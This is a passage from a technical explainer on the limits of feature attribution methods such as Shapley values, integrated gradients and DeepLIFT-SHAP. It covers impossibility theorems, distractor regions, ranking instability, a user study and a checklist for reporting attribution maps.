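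Increasing a feature that has a positive score may not raise the output, as the earlier drug dose example showed. The function $f(x)=3x-2x^2$ is another example. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, $x$ gets a score of +1, but the slope at 1 is −1.

A score of zero can mislead in the same way. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, $x$ gets a score of zero for the function $4x(1-x)$ because the function is 0 at both points, although its slope at the input is −4. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of survival.

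They prove that no way of reading the scores can avoid such mistakes for every model. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (locally accurate) and linear. Linearity here requires only that, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients qualify. DeepLIFT-SHAP also meets the linearity requirement in a network that computes each of these functions separately, which is enough for the proof.

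Suppose a user sees the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The user may follow any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all the models that rise in a given way, and the sensitivity its lowest chance over all the models that fall in a given way. The theorem states that

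$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem assumes that some baseline values of feature $j$ lie more than $\delta$ from its value in the input. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

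The proof uses models that depend on feature $j$ alone, through some function $f_j$. Local accuracy then determines the score completely:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(B_j)],$$

where $B_j$ is the feature's value in a random baseline. The second term depends on the function far from the input, so one can keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. Three functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 illustrate this:

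| Function | Slope at 1 | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | +1 | +1 |
| $3x$ up to $x=0.5$, then $2-x$ | −1 | +1 |
| $2-x$ | −1 | −1 |

The first two functions have the same score and opposite slopes, so no rule that uses only the score can predict both slopes correctly. The last two functions are identical from 0.5 upwards, yet their scores have opposite signs.

This is a worst-case result. One pair of models is enough to make a rule fail, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this by averaging over a simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, an input of 1, and baselines whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the score is $0.4a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

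Their proposition puts this error rate between 25% and 50%, but it omits the condition that the baselines average zero. If every baseline is 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even in this small family of models.

### The test on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the inference on conventionally trained networks, using five tabular data sets and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples.

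The first task tested whether a feature's attribution score could predict if the average output was higher with the feature above its original value or below it. The correct answer was found by moving the feature through 20 values, up to 10% of its range on either side, while holding the other features fixed. The second task tested whether the size of the score could predict if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

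Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance, so those results are not evidence that complete and linear methods do worse than others on photographs.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the gradient did better on tabular data because those networks were simpler, so the slope at a point remained a good guide further away. The image task was also hard because it used ten randomly chosen pixels per image, and a single pixel barely affects a classifier's output. When they tried very small changes, rounding hid the effect completely. They computed Shapley scores for images by hiding blocks of pixels, which gives little information about any one pixel. People usually read an attribution map by region, but the experiment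 did not test regions or DeepLIFT-SHAP.

The theorem concerns small changes near the input, while the scores describe a difference from a baseline. For $3x-2x^2$, the score of +1 correctly predicts that returning $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1. The theorem shows that a score of this kind, taken alone, cannot guarantee a correct answer about nearby inputs. It does not compare methods, so it does not show that attribution methods must disagree with one another, as Sarpong and Commey conclude.

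Someone who needs to know how changing an input would affect the output can usually find out directly. The derivative gives the effect of a small enough change, although how small depends on the network. For larger changes, they can change the input and run the network again. Suppose the output never changes by more than 1 unit per unit of a pixel's brightness. If brightening the pixel by some amount up to 0.05 changes the output by 0.01, then the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Testing eleven brightness increases chosen uniformly at random from the range would therefore detect a change with a probability of at least 91%.

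The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features change at once. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time. That figure covers every combination of changes to the pixels, whereas checking one particular change, such as erasing the watermark, takes one extra run.

### Would removing the region lower the score?

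A positive Shapley value is an average, so it can include coalitions in which the feature does harm. Suppose a region D of a photograph raises a class's logit by 2 when it is the only thing visible. The rest of the photograph raises it by 5 without D, and the whole photograph raises it by only 4. As one of two players, D gets

$$\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(4-5)=0.5.$$

The score is positive, yet removing D would raise the logit by 1.

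Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call such a region a contextual distractor. Their definition requires only that adding the region D to the rest of the image lowers the logit of the class being explained, even if the predicted class stays the same. A distractor can still raise that logit when little else is visible, which is why its average contribution can be positive.

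They compare Shapley values with the least core, another rule from cooperative game theory. The least core also divides the whole total, but instead of averaging marginal contributions it limits how far any coalition's combined share can fall below what the coalition earns by itself. Writing $x(S)$ for the combined share of coalition $S$, the rule finds the smallest $\varepsilon\ge 0$ for which some division satisfies

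$$x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }S.$$

With only two players, the least core gives D the same 0.5 as before. The rules can give different results if we divide the rest of the photograph into two halves. Suppose each half is worth 1 alone and 3 with D, and the other values are unchanged. D now adds 2 to the empty coalition, 2 to either half and −1 to both halves together, so its Shapley value is 1. In the least core, D alone must get at least $2-\varepsilon$ and the two halves together at least $5-\varepsilon$, of a total of 4. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, so D gets 0.5.

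The general argument is short. Let $C$ be everything except D, and let $r_m=v(N)-v(C)$ be the effect of adding D to the complete rest of the image. Since $C$ gets at least $v(C)-\varepsilon$, D gets at most $r_m+\varepsilon$. The Shapley value of D as a single player is the average of $r_0,\dots,r_m$, where $r_j$ is its average marginal contribution to coalitions of $j$ other players. It follows that

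$$\phi_D-x(D)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}r_j-r_m-\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which equals the gap. The gap is largest when D helps in most partial images but harms the complete one.

To create a distractor, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds, and added a red marker to every dog picture and to 30% of the cat pictures, which made the marker a sign of dogs. For each network, they then selected 100 cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat logit when the visible parts of the picture gave weak evidence for a cat, and lowered it when the evidence was strong. The marker's patches had an average Shapley value of 0.220 and an average least-core share of 0.041 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.419 and −0.221 for a vision transformer.

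They next looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which human annotators have marked features that are not part of the main object. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and kept regions whose average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. The table gives the average total score of a region, with randomly placed regions for comparison:

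| Network and regions | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer, 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer, random regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the scene lowered the "stove" logit from 9.0 to 7.8. The fire still had a Shapley score of 3.60, compared with a least core score of 0.85. In a similar test, a flag on a flagpole lowered the "flagpole" logit from 9.87 to 7.05. Its Shapley score was 3.76 and its least core score was 1.77.

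These results show that, on real photographs, removing a region with a positive score is not always harmful. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose regions for this reversal. They also filled hidden patches with an average colour, and ResNet-50 can respond strangely to heavily masked images, so part of the effect in weak contexts may come from the masking.

The least core does not solve the removal problem either. The fire and the flag still have positive shares, and in the three-player example D gets +0.5 although removing it helps. Several divisions can satisfy the least core's conditions, so a program needs another rule to choose one. The program also has to work with a sample of the coalitions, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite related work in which sampling made harmful features harder to identify.

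The disagreement arises because the methods weight contexts differently. When Nagarajan and colleagues used averages that put more weight on nearly complete images, the marker's score fell, on ResNet-50 from 0.457 above the least-core share to 0.145 below it. Putting all the weight on the complete image would give the effect of removing D. This measure does not detect duplicate features, as the 1 OR 1 example showed, but it is the right one for a claim about removal, and it takes one extra run of the network.

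### Is it a ranking of causes?

People often sort the features by score and read the list as a ranking of causes. One difficulty is that the order may change when someone trains the same network again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

- Faithful: it agrees with the order of the scores in each model.
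- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness as a name for local accuracy.)

The proof assumes that when two features are correlated, such as a tumour's perimeter and area, training can produce one model in which perimeter scores higher and another in which area does. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. If that ranking is also stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

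The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, so it matters how often the assumption holds. There is good reason to expect it to hold when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a network gives another network that is just as accurate, with the two features' attribution scores exchanged. The random initial weights then determine which of the two networks training finds.

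Caraker and colleagues measured how feature rankings differ between models trained with different random seeds. They used a data set of breast tumours with 30 features and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value. They called a pair of features unstable if more than 10% of model pairs disagreed about its order. The unstable pairs made up 37% of all feature pairs for boosted decision trees and 87% for small neural networks. A perimeter measurement and an area measurement, which had a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of comparisons between tree models and 40% between networks.

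Noise in the Shapley estimates explains only a little of this instability. When the estimation was repeated on one fixed network with new background samples, 11% of the pairs were unstable, or 4% with more samples. But the main figures also include differences between test sets, because each seed used its own split of the data. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs for the trees fell from 37% to 23%.

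Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for single inputs must be at least as unstable as these averages, because averaging over inputs reduces the variance. It does, but it can also reduce the gap between two features. Perimeter may matter much more for one patient and area for another, and both rankings may be stable even though the two averages are nearly tied. The instability of the map for a single photograph therefore has to be measured.

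Their remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report a tie when the difference is too small to trust. Averaging 25 models reduced the disagreement between correlated features to below 1% in simulated data, but it was still 30% for the tumour's perimeter and area. They report zero disagreement with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they had no second group of 50 to compare with the first.

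The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas an auditor may need to know how the one network in use uses its inputs. A ranking can be correct for that network even if a retrained copy would reverse it. Such a ranking supports a claim about the network, but not a claim that perimeter is a better guide to cancer than area.

Even a perfectly stable ranking of features would not rank them as causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings from published work, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". A network may rely on a tumour's perimeter because malignant tumours tend to be large, but a large perimeter does not make a tumour malignant. Interventional values do not avoid this problem, because they describe only the model.

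Correlation also makes the causal question hard to answer by experiment when changing one feature shifts the other. Caraker and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to tell which feature has the larger effect then grows as $1/(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that remains. Raising $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of observations needed by 100. An experiment that changes one feature without changing the other avoids this problem.

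Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so their ranking by attribution within a region deserves little attention. For tabular data, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total attribution for a group of correlated features without ranking its members. Region totals are the natural equivalent for images, though their experiments did not include images.

### Do people decide better with the scores?

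An explanation could be useful even if people draw some wrong conclusions from it. The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this most directly, with 3,735 case reviews on five data sets about fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw the case, the model's score and usually a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons. Some cases came without an explanation. Reviewers judged whether each case was a risk and stated how confident they were.

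In the study cited in the discussion of baselines, no version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from a 24% reduction to a 19% increase, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm. Explanations also did not reliably speed up the slowest decisions.

The explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. Conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, baselines chosen to change the model's decision by 55%, and a mean baseline by 49%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. These results are consistent with that, but stronger evidence would be that reviewers accepted the model's wrong predictions more often when they had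 an explanation.

In the same study, standard measures of an explanation's faithfulness and stability had no positive association with how clear people found it or how confident they were. Reviewers were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. An attribution that passes a deletion test may describe the network well, but this gives no reason to expect the people who read it to make better decisions.

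Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider their findings consistent with earlier studies of people working with explained predictions. Image maps might help more than bar charts, because a radiologist can see at once that a map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, and a bar chart offers no equivalent. Testing whether this improves diagnoses would require a separate trial that includes a group shown the prediction without a map.

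### What to state beside the map

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers the question (the model and output, the features, the baseline), the method (the value function, the sampling or path, the axioms it satisfies, the approximation error) and the evidence (randomisation tests, measures of faithfulness and stability, known failure modes).

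A complete list can still be hard to interpret if a test result has nothing to compare it with. The example for an image classifier gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the fill and the score of a random ranking, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

For DeepLIFT-SHAP, a short table beside the map can hold the essentials. The entries below use invented figures for the photograph of a dog, compared with wolves:

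| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Dog logit minus wolf logit, which is 3 on the photograph |
| Features | Colour values, added up with their signs over 12 regions |
| Baselines | 200 random wolf photographs from the training set, with an average output of −6 |
| Method | DeepLIFT-SHAP with the Rescale rule, with the library and version; standard error of each region's score at most 0.3 |
| Error in the sum | At most 0.0006 for any baseline, out of an average difference of 9 |
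| Tests passed | The map changed when the last layer was randomised; removing regions in order of score lowered the output faster than 97 of 100 random orders, with the wolf photographs as the fill |
| Tests failed | With a blurred fill, the order did no better than random |

The map should also indicate whether its colours show signed or absolute scores and whether those scores have been smoothed or rescaled. The table should include the failed test because it limits the conclusion to the comparison with wolves.

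If the collar's score is 5, DeepLIFT-SHAP attributes to the collar about 5 of the 9 points separating this photograph from the average wolf photograph. This does not show that the network would have chosen "wolf" without the collar. To claim that, one has to cover the collar, run the network again and report the new logits along with what was used to cover it.
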